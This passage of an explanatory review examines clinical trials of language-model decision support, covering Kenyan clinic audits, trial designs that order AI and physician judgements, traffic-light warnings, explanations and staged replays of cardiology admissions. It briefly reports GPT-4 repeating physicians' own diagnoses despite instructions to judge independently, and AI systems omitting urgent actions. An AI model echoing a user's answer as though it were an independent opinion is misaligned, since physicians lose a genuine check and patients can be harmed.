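Neither kind of experiment shows how often wrong advice reaches patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined AI Consult, a tool used in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company. Most of the clinics' staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. An officer could press a button to send their notes on a patient to GPT-4o and receive suggestions within the record. Officers used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Kenyan physicians later reviewed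 a sample of 1,469 of these.

| Finding | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Officer's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 (37%) |
| Tool gave actively harmful advice | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful advice fully reflected in the final notes | 25 (1.7%) |
| Harmful advice partly reflected in the final notes | 42 (2.9%) |
| Tool's advice removed or reduced a risk in the first notes | 118 (8.0%) |
| Officer kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 (25%) |

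Of 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) reached the final documentation. The reviewers rated 37 of the 115 as major safety concerns and the rest as minor. The most common fault was an inappropriate drug, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

Agweyu and colleagues compare the 58% with the 22% of cases in which officers acted on beneficial advice, and conclude that officers were much more likely to adopt harmful advice. The comparison may be misleading. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who changes nothing is counted as adopting harmful advice after such an endorsement, but as ignoring good advice after a helpful correction. In 62% of all consultations,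 officers changed nothing in response to the tool, so reluctance to revise their notes could explain much of the difference, even if they were not especially drawn to bad advice.

The ratings are also uncertain. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases, and many of the 37 were matters of judgement. The study had no comparison group, and officers may have used the tool mainly for difficult patients.

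In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the same 16 clinics to work with or without a later version of AI Consult between April and July 2025. This version ran automatically and showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool and in 2.0% of 4,654 whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others.

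The plausible range runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Wrong advice therefore did not cause a large net increase in treatment failures, although the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm. Officers with the tool also wrote better notes, with 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), also found a benefit. Diagnostic errors fell by 16%, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025). Staff from OpenAI and Penda Health wrote the earlier study together.

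In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe in 92% of cases and as unsafe to some degree in 4%. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, at most 42 of which could have involved unsafe advice. Officers therefore ignored good advice, or followed only part of it, far more often than they accepted bad advice.

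### Why wrong advice is convincing

A language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". When it does, a physician can learn little from the quality of the explanation about whether the diagnosis is correct. The three reviewers in Pakistan also gave marks for listing possible diagnoses, evidence and next steps, all of which physicians could copy from a language model. Physicians may therefore have lost some marks because they copied the model's text, not because it changed their minds.

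Time pressure is a plausible reason physicians accept wrong AI advice, because checking the advice takes time. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes. According to the Pakistani trial's protocol, growing mental demands during a session might also affect the quality of decisions. But everyone in that trial had the same 75 minutes, so its results can't show how much a longer session would have helped.

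Advice may also have more influence on a physician who has not yet formed a judgement. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu describes experiments in which people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians did too, especially when they also saw the model's explanation first. An early recommendation can determine which findings a physician looks for.

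An error that the physician and the AI share is harder to notice than a disagreement between them. The Kenyan tool worked from the officer's own notes. If an officer misses a stiff neck and doesn't record it, the model can't use it to suggest meningitis. If the model then agrees with a diagnosis of flu, its agreement looks like a second opinion but is weak evidence, because both conclusions depend on the same incomplete examination. Planted errors don't test this problem well, since they usually create a conflict that an attentive physician can see.

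### Loss of skill

Rejecting wrong advice requires the skill to recognise it, and that skill may fade with disuse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

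A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter if AI caused it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, which were only a few months apart. The study also doesn't show whether doctors became less able to see adenomas or looked less carefully because a machine usually helps. Lost attention might be easier to reverse than lost skill. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different task from weighing symptoms and test results, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to diagnosis in general.

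The report of the Kenyan trial cites this study when it warns that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, and it calls for research into designs that might build those skills instead. The trial lasted less than three months and measured how officers performed while they had the tool. Skill loss is another possible reason why the US radiologists who used AI to look for lung clots rejected fewer of its results in their second year.

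### How physicians can trust AI too little and still follow its errors

A physician who gives AI advice too little weight can still be misled by it. Suppose a physician is 60% sure of the correct diagnosis when an AI tool recommends the only other possibility. If the tool is right 90% of the time, whichever diagnosis is correct, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 9. A physician who gives the advice its proper weight divides the odds of the correct diagnosis by 9, from 1.5 to 0.17, which lowers its probability to 14%. One who gives the advice only half its proper weight, like someone with a weight of 0.5 in the Danish experiment, divides the odds by 3 and ends at 33%. Both physicians now favour the wrong diagnosis.

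Following wrong advice is therefore not always a mistake in reasoning. In this example, it was the best choice given what the physician knew. In the Pakistani trial, half of one group's recommendations contained planted errors, and no physician could have known that in advance. When there are two possible diagnoses and a tool is right only half the time, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the physician's estimate. The Danish experiment's results don't contradict those of trials with planted errors, because the experiment measured how much weight physicians gave the advice, while the trials measure how much accuracy physicians lose.

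The form of the output may explain some of the real differences in how readily physicians follow AI. The Danish tool gave only a positive or negative result and the chest X-ray model gave probabilities, so physicians had to work out what the output meant for the patient. GPT-4o gives a diagnosis in words, with an argument for it, and accepting that takes less effort than using a likelihood ratio.

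The physician's confidence beforehand probably matters as well. Danish doctors often see urinary infections and had already stated an estimate when the result appeared, whereas nobody had any experience of Lyndsay syndrome. Agweyu and colleagues describe a test of G-AMIE, a Google system, with simulated patients. Nurse practitioners and physician associates appeared to do better with its help than more highly trained physicians, who were more confident but no more accurate. People who already have a plan can still be swayed by advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) report in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan before they saw a language model's feedback, then changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients.

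Some advice is also much easier to check. An officer needs only a minute to look up the right dose of cetirizine, an allergy drug, for a two-year-old, and in one Kenyan consultation the tool prompted a correction to that dose. Checking whether a list of diagnoses omits the right one requires the knowledge that the officer wanted from the tool. The wrong labels for Lyndsay syndrome were even harder to detect, because no single patient could reveal the error. When Kenyan officers did change their notes, 79% of the changed records had a new treatment plan and 33% had a new list of possible diagnoses. This difference could be because people act more readily on advice they can check, or because treatment plans needed more correction.

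The studies differ in all these respects, and in the AI's accuracy and its users' training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. An experiment could isolate the effect of the advice's form by giving physicians the same advice about the same patients, sometimes as a number and sometimes as an argument.

Telling physicians to trust AI less would probably reduce both its harmful and its helpful influence. If the Kenyan officers had ignored the tool in the reviewed consultations, they would have avoided at most 67 harmful recommendations and lost 118 improvements in safety. A useful safeguard has to make people more sceptical of wrong advice than of right advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of 72 physicians in which researchers attempted this with a behavioural nudge.

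## Who judges first and what the AI shows

Whoever installs an AI tool in a clinic decides when physicians see its answer and what appears beside it. These choices are a form of human oversight, because they affect whether a physician notices a mistake before acting on it. Researchers running early trials of language models paid little attention to these choices. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources, while the other had only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from 4 points lower with GPT-4 to 8 points higher.

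GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. It could therefore give good answers, but physicians used few of them in their final answers. The trial took place in late 2023, when many physicians had little practice with such tools, and about a third of its participants had never used generative AI. One proposed explanation was that they didn't know how to prompt GPT-4. Another possibility is that the problem was giving physicians a chat window and leaving them to work out how to use it.

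### AI first or physician first

A year later, some of the same researchers tested a more structured arrangement. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to give its own assessment, list its agreements and disagreements with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. One group of 27 physicians saw the model's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the model's assessment and could revise their answers.

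Physicians scored 85% when they used the AI first and 82% when they used it second, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, and its score did not differ significantly from those of the assisted physicians.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, because the trial had no separate control group. The gain in that group is hard to interpret because its physicians looked at each case twice, and a second look might have improved some answers even without AI. They also knew they could revise their first answer, so some may have put less effort into it. The AI-first physicians had only one attempt at each case, so comparing them with the other group's first answers avoids the second-look problem.

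AI first scored 3 points higher than the other order, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect a patient most directly, AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). In earlier research, suggestions from diagnostic software also improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards (cited in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*).

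These results don't settle which order is better for oversight. The model outscored unassisted physicians by a wide margin and its answers contained no planted errors, so any arrangement that makes physicians defer to it will raise their scores. The order matters for oversight mainly when the model is wrong, and a trial with a mostly correct model contains few such cases.

Asking the physician first also records what the physician thought before seeing the AI. Everett and colleagues could therefore count the cases in which the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose after the physician saw the model's assessment (52 of 146, or 36%) and those in which it fell (12, or 8%). With AI first, nobody can tell which answers the model made worse. A hospital that stored physicians' first answers could monitor whether the model improves or worsens them in routine use. The added time seems modest.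 Cases took an average of 688 seconds with AI second and 631 with AI first, although the gap grew to 92 seconds once the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the procedure.

Physicians who answer first are still influenced by the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, then saw an AI estimate and gave a final answer. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate (0.51 of the distance), and they moved further under time pressure. An expert who started at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically have ended near 50%. Moving halfway is sensible if the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. But time pressure gives an expert no reason to think the AI is more accurate, so the larger shift is harder to defend.

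*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an arrangement between the two, in which the software makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient. Its researchers noted a sign of overreliance. Suggestions at this stage can remind the physician to ask a question they would have forgotten, but they can also steer the physician away from questions that would have exposed an error in the AI's answer.

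### Keeping the two opinions independent

When the physician answers first, the AI may repeat the physician's opinion. In the AI-second group, physicians pasted their own answers into the chat together with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to disregard those answers in its own assessment, but it did not always do so. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the model's supposedly independent list in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

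The researchers made this comparison after the trial, on a small sample. Physicians in the AI-first group had already seen the model's list, so copying from it should have increased the overlap, yet nearly all of them named at least one diagnosis that wasn't on it. Still, 14 cases against one is a large difference. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that a clinician's input can push a model toward either kind of recommendation.

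Conversely, a model that has already given an answer can change it too rarely. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested a model on 92 cases in which its earlier answer was wrong and the physician's was right. The model switched to the physician's answer only about 30% of the time, and only 19.6% of the time when the prompt used direct persuasion. The order in which a model receives opinions can therefore affect its answer, much as it affects a physician's.

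Agreement between a physician and an AI is informative only if each could have disagreed. Suppose each of 200 patients has one of two possible diagnoses, the physician is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 85%, and their errors are unrelated. Now suppose the AI receives the physician's answer and repeats it half the time.

| | Independent AI | AI that repeats the physician half of the time |
|---|---|---|
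| Cases in which they agree | 142 | 171 |
| Share of agreed diagnoses that are correct | 96% | 87% |
| Physician's 40 errors that the AI contradicts | 34 | 17 |

The second AI seems more useful because it agrees with the physician more often, but it contradicts only half as many of the physician's errors. Its agreement is also weaker evidence that the physician is right, and a physician can't tell this from the screen. In the trial, 97% of physicians in the AI-second group said the tool's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses, including some whose list the tool had only repeated.

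*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports a similar pattern among radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When residents changed their rating of how suspicious an image was, they gave several reasons, including that they had overlooked a finding. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

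Software can keep the physician and the model from repeating each other's answers by sending the case to the model without the physician's answers, then holding back the model's result until the physician has answered. A separate step can then compare the two answers. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both preliminary judgements before either side receives the other's, but presents this as an untested idea. Even then, the two judgements would not be fully independent if both relied on the same incomplete notes.

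### Warnings that can themselves be wrong

A warning beside the AI's advice could help physicians see when to check it more carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning with 72 physicians in Pakistan who had received training in AI. They worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

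Three language models produced the rating: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model family that had also written the advice. Each stated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives the rules:

- red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets
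- orange if it was above that figure but below 100%
- green if all three models were 100% confident

If the score covers all six cases, as the registration suggests, the gain on the flawed recommendations must have outweighed any loss on the correct ones. There could still have been a loss, because a gain of 20 points in the three flawed cases and a loss of 5 in the other three would average out to almost the same result. Physicians also saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the overall difference doesn't show which of them helped.

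A traffic light is a diagnostic test of the advice, with false positives and false negatives. For example, it might turn red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 100 recommendations produce 45 red lights, of which 35 (78%) are justified. If only 10 in 100 are wrong, 7 of the 25 red lights (28%) are justified. A physician who had learned in the trial to reject anything marked red would then reject 18 good recommendations to avoid 7 bad ones, and the other 3 bad ones would not be marked red.

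Missing red lights could be more common in practice than in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and a language model may detect an error that a person added to its text more easily than one it would make itself. If all three models learned the same outdated drug dose, they will all be confident in it. The physician then sees green or orange and may check less carefully than with no light. The researchers reduced this risk somewhat by reserving green for cases where all three models were certain and by keeping a general safety warning on the screen.

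The colours also depend on the models' stated confidence being accurate. If ChatGPT is right on 90% of test questions and the three models are 85% confident in its advice, the light is red, even though, if that confidence is well calibrated, such advice is right 85% of the time. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 55% give the same colour as three ratings of 85%, though the model that gave 55% may have found something the others missed.

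### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help physicians find the AI's errors without a warning. In the 2023 JAMA trial, heat maps on chest X-rays did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Written reasoning might do better, because physicians can check its claims against the patient. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from short descriptions and scans. The control group had no AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

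| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was right | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges cover separate figures for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. With step-by-step reasoning, no wrong diagnosis had a correct explanation, so there is only one figure instead of a range.

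Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with no real explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which suggests that they were not judging the advice by the strength of the argument.

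Part of the benefit came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gave it one more correct diagnosis in 20. When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning format still did best. But among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, they found no significant advantage for reasoning. Radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. This comparison excludes the cases where the formats differed most, so it can't rule out a benefit.

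The study is therefore more consistent with the earlier failures of explanation than its headline result suggests. Physicians who see the AI's reasoning may accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, without getting better at rejecting bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

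The poor result for the list is more surprising, because physicians learn to write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases with the list, five with the bare diagnosis and four with the reasoning, and these were not all the same cases. A few very plausible wrong answers could account for much of the difference.

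### Showing a likelihood ratio

When an AI tool displays a probability, the physician has to work out how to combine it with their own estimate. A tool can do this arithmetic itself by expressing its output as a likelihood ratio. It divides the model's odds for the patient by the odds for an average patient in the model's data, then multiplies the physician's pretest odds by this ratio.

Suppose that 30% of the women in a model's data had a urinary infection, and that the model estimates a 46% probability of infection for the woman with urinary symptoms. These figures correspond to odds of 0.43 and 0.85, so the likelihood ratio is about 2. Like the positive dipstick, the model's output raises her doctor's estimate from 20% to 33%. With a treatment threshold of 40%, the doctor would prescribe if they adopted the model's 46%, but not if they used the updated estimate of 33%.

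The right figure depends on why the doctor started at 20% rather than 30%. If the patient's mild symptoms are the reason and the model had no information about symptoms, 33% is correct, provided the model's evidence is independent of them. But if the model also used the symptoms, they have lowered the estimate twice, once in the doctor's 20% and again in the model's ratio, even though the display multiplied correctly. The correct estimate is then 46%, unless the doctor knows something else that the model doesn't.

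The tool would need a ratio calculated among women with similarly mild symptoms, which in this example is about 3.4. Applying that ratio to the doctor's 20% gives 46% again. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) makes the same argument about ordinary tests. A doctor may estimate the probability of a clot in a swollen leg from a clinical score and then apply a test's average sensitivity and specificity. If the test's accuracy varies with the findings in that score, the average figures don't match the information behind the pretest probability, which distorts the result. The problem is harder for software because it has no record of which findings influenced the doctor's estimate.

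A likelihood ratio also preserves errors in the starting estimate. The practitioners in the US survey typically put the probability of pneumonia at 80% before an X-ray, so their final estimates would still have been far too high if a tool had done the updating. A well-calibrated probability from a model could have corrected their estimates, but it would not have reflected anything they had noticed at the bedside.

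UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, would compare the two displays directly. About 100 clinicians will each read eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the history alone, see an AI output, and then revise their estimates and choose tests and treatments. The trial crosses two factors:

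| | Estimate alone | With a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predicted probability | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Physician's estimate updated by a likelihood ratio | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

Each clinician will see all four conditions, and half of their cases will have deliberately misleading predictions. The trial can therefore test whether a display that helps when the AI is right does harm when it is wrong. The registry entry lists the trial as not yet open to participants and gives no results. Because the researchers will write the predictions themselves, the trial will test how clinicians use each display, but not how often a real model's evidence overlaps with the history.

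### What an uncertainty interval adds

The UCSF trial's second factor is the interval, such as "30%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 50%". A risk of 30% expresses uncertainty about whether the patient is ill. The interval also expresses uncertainty about the 30% itself, which can arise when the model learned from few patients like this one.

A wide interval does not by itself change whether to treat now. Under the invented values for antibiotics, treatment brings three units of benefit when needed and two units of harm when not. If the woman's risk is 30%, treating has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5. If her risk is instead equally likely to be 10% or 50%, treating is worth −1.5 in the first case and +0.5 in the second, which again averages −0.5. On these values, a doctor who prescribes because the top of the interval is above the 40% threshold has made a mistake.

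The interval does affect whether the doctor should find out more. If a further question could reveal which of the two risks is correct, the doctor could treat only if the risk is 50%, and the expected value would rise from 0 (for not treating) to 0.25. With an interval from 28% to 32%, the same question would not be worth asking. An interval can also help the doctor decide how much weight to give the model relative to other evidence.

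Physicians could easily read too much into a narrow interval around a risk estimate. It usually reflects how precisely the model has estimated the risk for patients with the same recorded data. If the record omits an important symptom, or the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, the interval can be narrow and still far from the patient's true risk.

### Leaving some cases to the physician

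A model can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is too low. With deferral, the system compares how well the model and the physician are likely to do on a case, and leaves it to the physician when the physician is likely to do better. Everett and colleagues describe earlier work on breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, in which Wilder and others trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to decide when to ask for their judgement or defer to it.

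A model's low confidence alone is a poor reason to hand a case to a physician, who may find it just as hard. Suppose a model gets 95% of 80 ordinary cases right and 60% of 20 complex ones, for a total of 88 correct decisions. Giving the complex cases to physicians raises the total to 91 if they get 75% of them right, but lowers it to about 85 if they get only 47% right.

The lower figure is plausible. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a model whose advice was good overall but weaker in complex cases. The researchers gave such cases to physicians, each of whom made one decision without AI. The physicians chose an optimal treatment in 106 of these 225 decisions (47.1%). A system that gave no advice in exactly these cases would leave physicians alone with decisions they often get wrong. Referring the cases to a specialist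 might help more than withholding advice.

Withholding advice can also mislead clinicians. A nurse who sees no sepsis alert may assume the patient is at low risk, although the model may have lacked the data to produce a score. A system that abstains therefore has to show that it has not assessed the patient. Physicians would also see the AI's advice only when its confidence is high, so over time they might trust it more than they would if they saw its failures.

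### Why one session may mislead

Nearly all of these experiments lasted an hour or so, but physicians' behaviour can change as they use a tool for longer. The radiologists, for example, rejected fewer of an AI's positive results in their second year with it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 considered that users' behaviour might change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial could measure, illustrated here with invented accuracy figures for a given month. Physicians who have never used the tool are right in 75% of cases.

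| Effect | Comparison in the same month | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the tool, compared with never using it | 80% − 75% = +5 points |
| Habituation | Continuous use until now, compared with first use | 77% − 80% = −3 points |
| Global | Continuous use until now, compared with never using it | 77% − 75% = +2 points |
| Skilling | Tool withdrawn after continuous use, compared with never using it | 70% − 75% = −5 points |

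The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. A one-session trial of this tool would show a gain of about 5 points. A hospital that adopted it would end up with a gain of 2 points, and its physicians would do worse than before adoption if the system went down.

A longer trial doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Many trials decide at random for each patient whether the physician sees the AI's advice, so each physician works with the tool on only some patients and gets only partly used to it. Suppose that an AI is right 85% of the time, and that physicians become 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it than on first use if they see its advice for every patient, but only 10 points more likely if they see it for half. Each additional agreement is right 85% of the time and wrong 15%, so the trial would eventually understate the tool's effect on accuracy by 0.10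 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 7 points. In this example, growing deference improves accuracy because the AI is usually right, even though physicians catch fewer of its errors.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some physicians always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. Comparing these groups at each point in time gives all four effects, but requires a larger trial. In their simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed about 175 physicians to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each patient if the bias grew strongly, and about 3,700 if it grew weakly. The paper contains no new data on physicians. Its method also assumes a tool that gives one fixed kind of recommendation, so it would need adapting for language models, whose answers depend on what each user types.

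A run of correct advice might affect how clinicians respond to later errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first read 10 mammograms with suggestions that were always correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The study had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so it can't show how much the opening run of correct advice contributed to the drop in accuracy.

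The effect of each device in this section could change with use. A physician who must enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may think carefully in an experiment, but after a few months may type the first plausible word and rely on the AI for the real answer. Red lights may lose their effect once most have turned out to be false alarms. Attitudes can shift even within an hour, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the share of physicians open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% before the session to 99% after it.

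## Correcting an AI system while the case is still changing

Most physicians in these experiments saw one AI answer about a case that was no longer changing. In a hospital, new results arrive almost every day, so a plan that a physician approves one day may be wrong the next.

A sequence of decisions also gives errors more chances to occur. If each case involved four decisions, and a quarter of all decisions were unsafe, with errors occurring independently, then 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of cases would contain at least one unsafe decision. A reviewer who checked only the final diagnosis could miss all of these errors. Some errors are omissions, which give the reviewer no recommendation to reject. If the system fails to recommend an urgent test, its other recommendations may all be sensible, and a physician can approve each of them without noticing that the test is missing.

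### Replaying 300 cases in stages

Chen and colleagues measured how often AI systems make unsafe decisions before reaching a correct diagnosis. They used 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 US cardiology admissions from the MIMIC-IV database and 108 written teaching cases from the public ASCENT collection. For the hospital patients, a new stage began on each day with new results. At each stage, the AI system received only the evidence clinicians could have had by then and its own earlier decisions, not the doctors' assessments or plans. It then listed possible diagnoses and recommended tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay, move or go home.

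Raters judged whether each recommendation was clinically defensible and how much harm it could foreseeably cause. Each decision received the worst rating given to any of its parts, including any urgent action it left out. It counted as potentially unsafe if the possible harm was moderate or severe. A language model rated every decision. For 300 of the 1,289 runs (each run was one system working through one case), three people with clinical backgrounds also rated each decision independently, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The researchers based their main results on these human ratings.

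The table shows how many of the runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis contained at least one bad decision. The first measure has 95% confidence intervals.

| Cases | Potentially unsafe decision | Clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9%) | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5%) | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3%) | 24.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Seven systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on the Chinese cases, but data rules barred the commercial models from MIMIC-IV. Among the three models that ran on all the cases, the figure for the Chinese hospital was 63.6%. The ASCENT cases also had fewer stages, which left fewer chances for error. Still, the problem also affected a strong model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successful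 runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

Omitted urgent actions were the most common failure in the Chinese cases, at 42.0%, compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early. The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the last stage before discharge, even though more evidence had accumulated by then.

The researchers also gave five models the complete record of the Chinese cases at every stage, instead of releasing the evidence gradually. With the complete record, 51% of the models' decisions before the final stage explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. By the language model's ratings, final diagnoses were no better than with staged evidence, but the share of runs with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%. A test that supplies the whole record at once therefore can't show how a system would behave at the bedside.

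The figure of 55.2% depends heavily on who judges harm. In a pilot study, ten raters assessed the same 50 decisions. Their agreement on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The language model classified half of all decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the human standard. The raters also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an early omission look more obvious than it was, although they were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. The audit did not rate the decisions of the doctors who treated these patients, so it can't show whether the AI systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

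### Rejecting a decision and explaining what was wrong

Chen and colleagues then tested whether feedback could return a system to safe decisions. They stopped each run at the first decision the audit had marked as a failure and let the same system continue through the next two stages under four conditions: no feedback, a bare rejection telling it to reconsider, a structured correction, or the same correction in prose. The correction named the problem, gave the right action and the reason for it, listed acceptable next steps and retracted any false information. Raters who did not know which feedback the system had received judged what happened after 150 of these first failures.

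| Feedback | Error resolved at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a plan without explaining why did almost nothing to correct the system's errors. About a quarter of errors disappeared without any feedback, perhaps because later results made the right action more obvious, and rejection alone raised that share by less than one percentage point. A plan may contain a dozen recommendations, and a system told only to reconsider can't tell which one was wrong or what was missing. The legal power to override an AI system therefore does little to improve its later decisions unless the physician also explains the error. The format of the explanation hardly mattered, since the prose version resolved 72.6% of errors.

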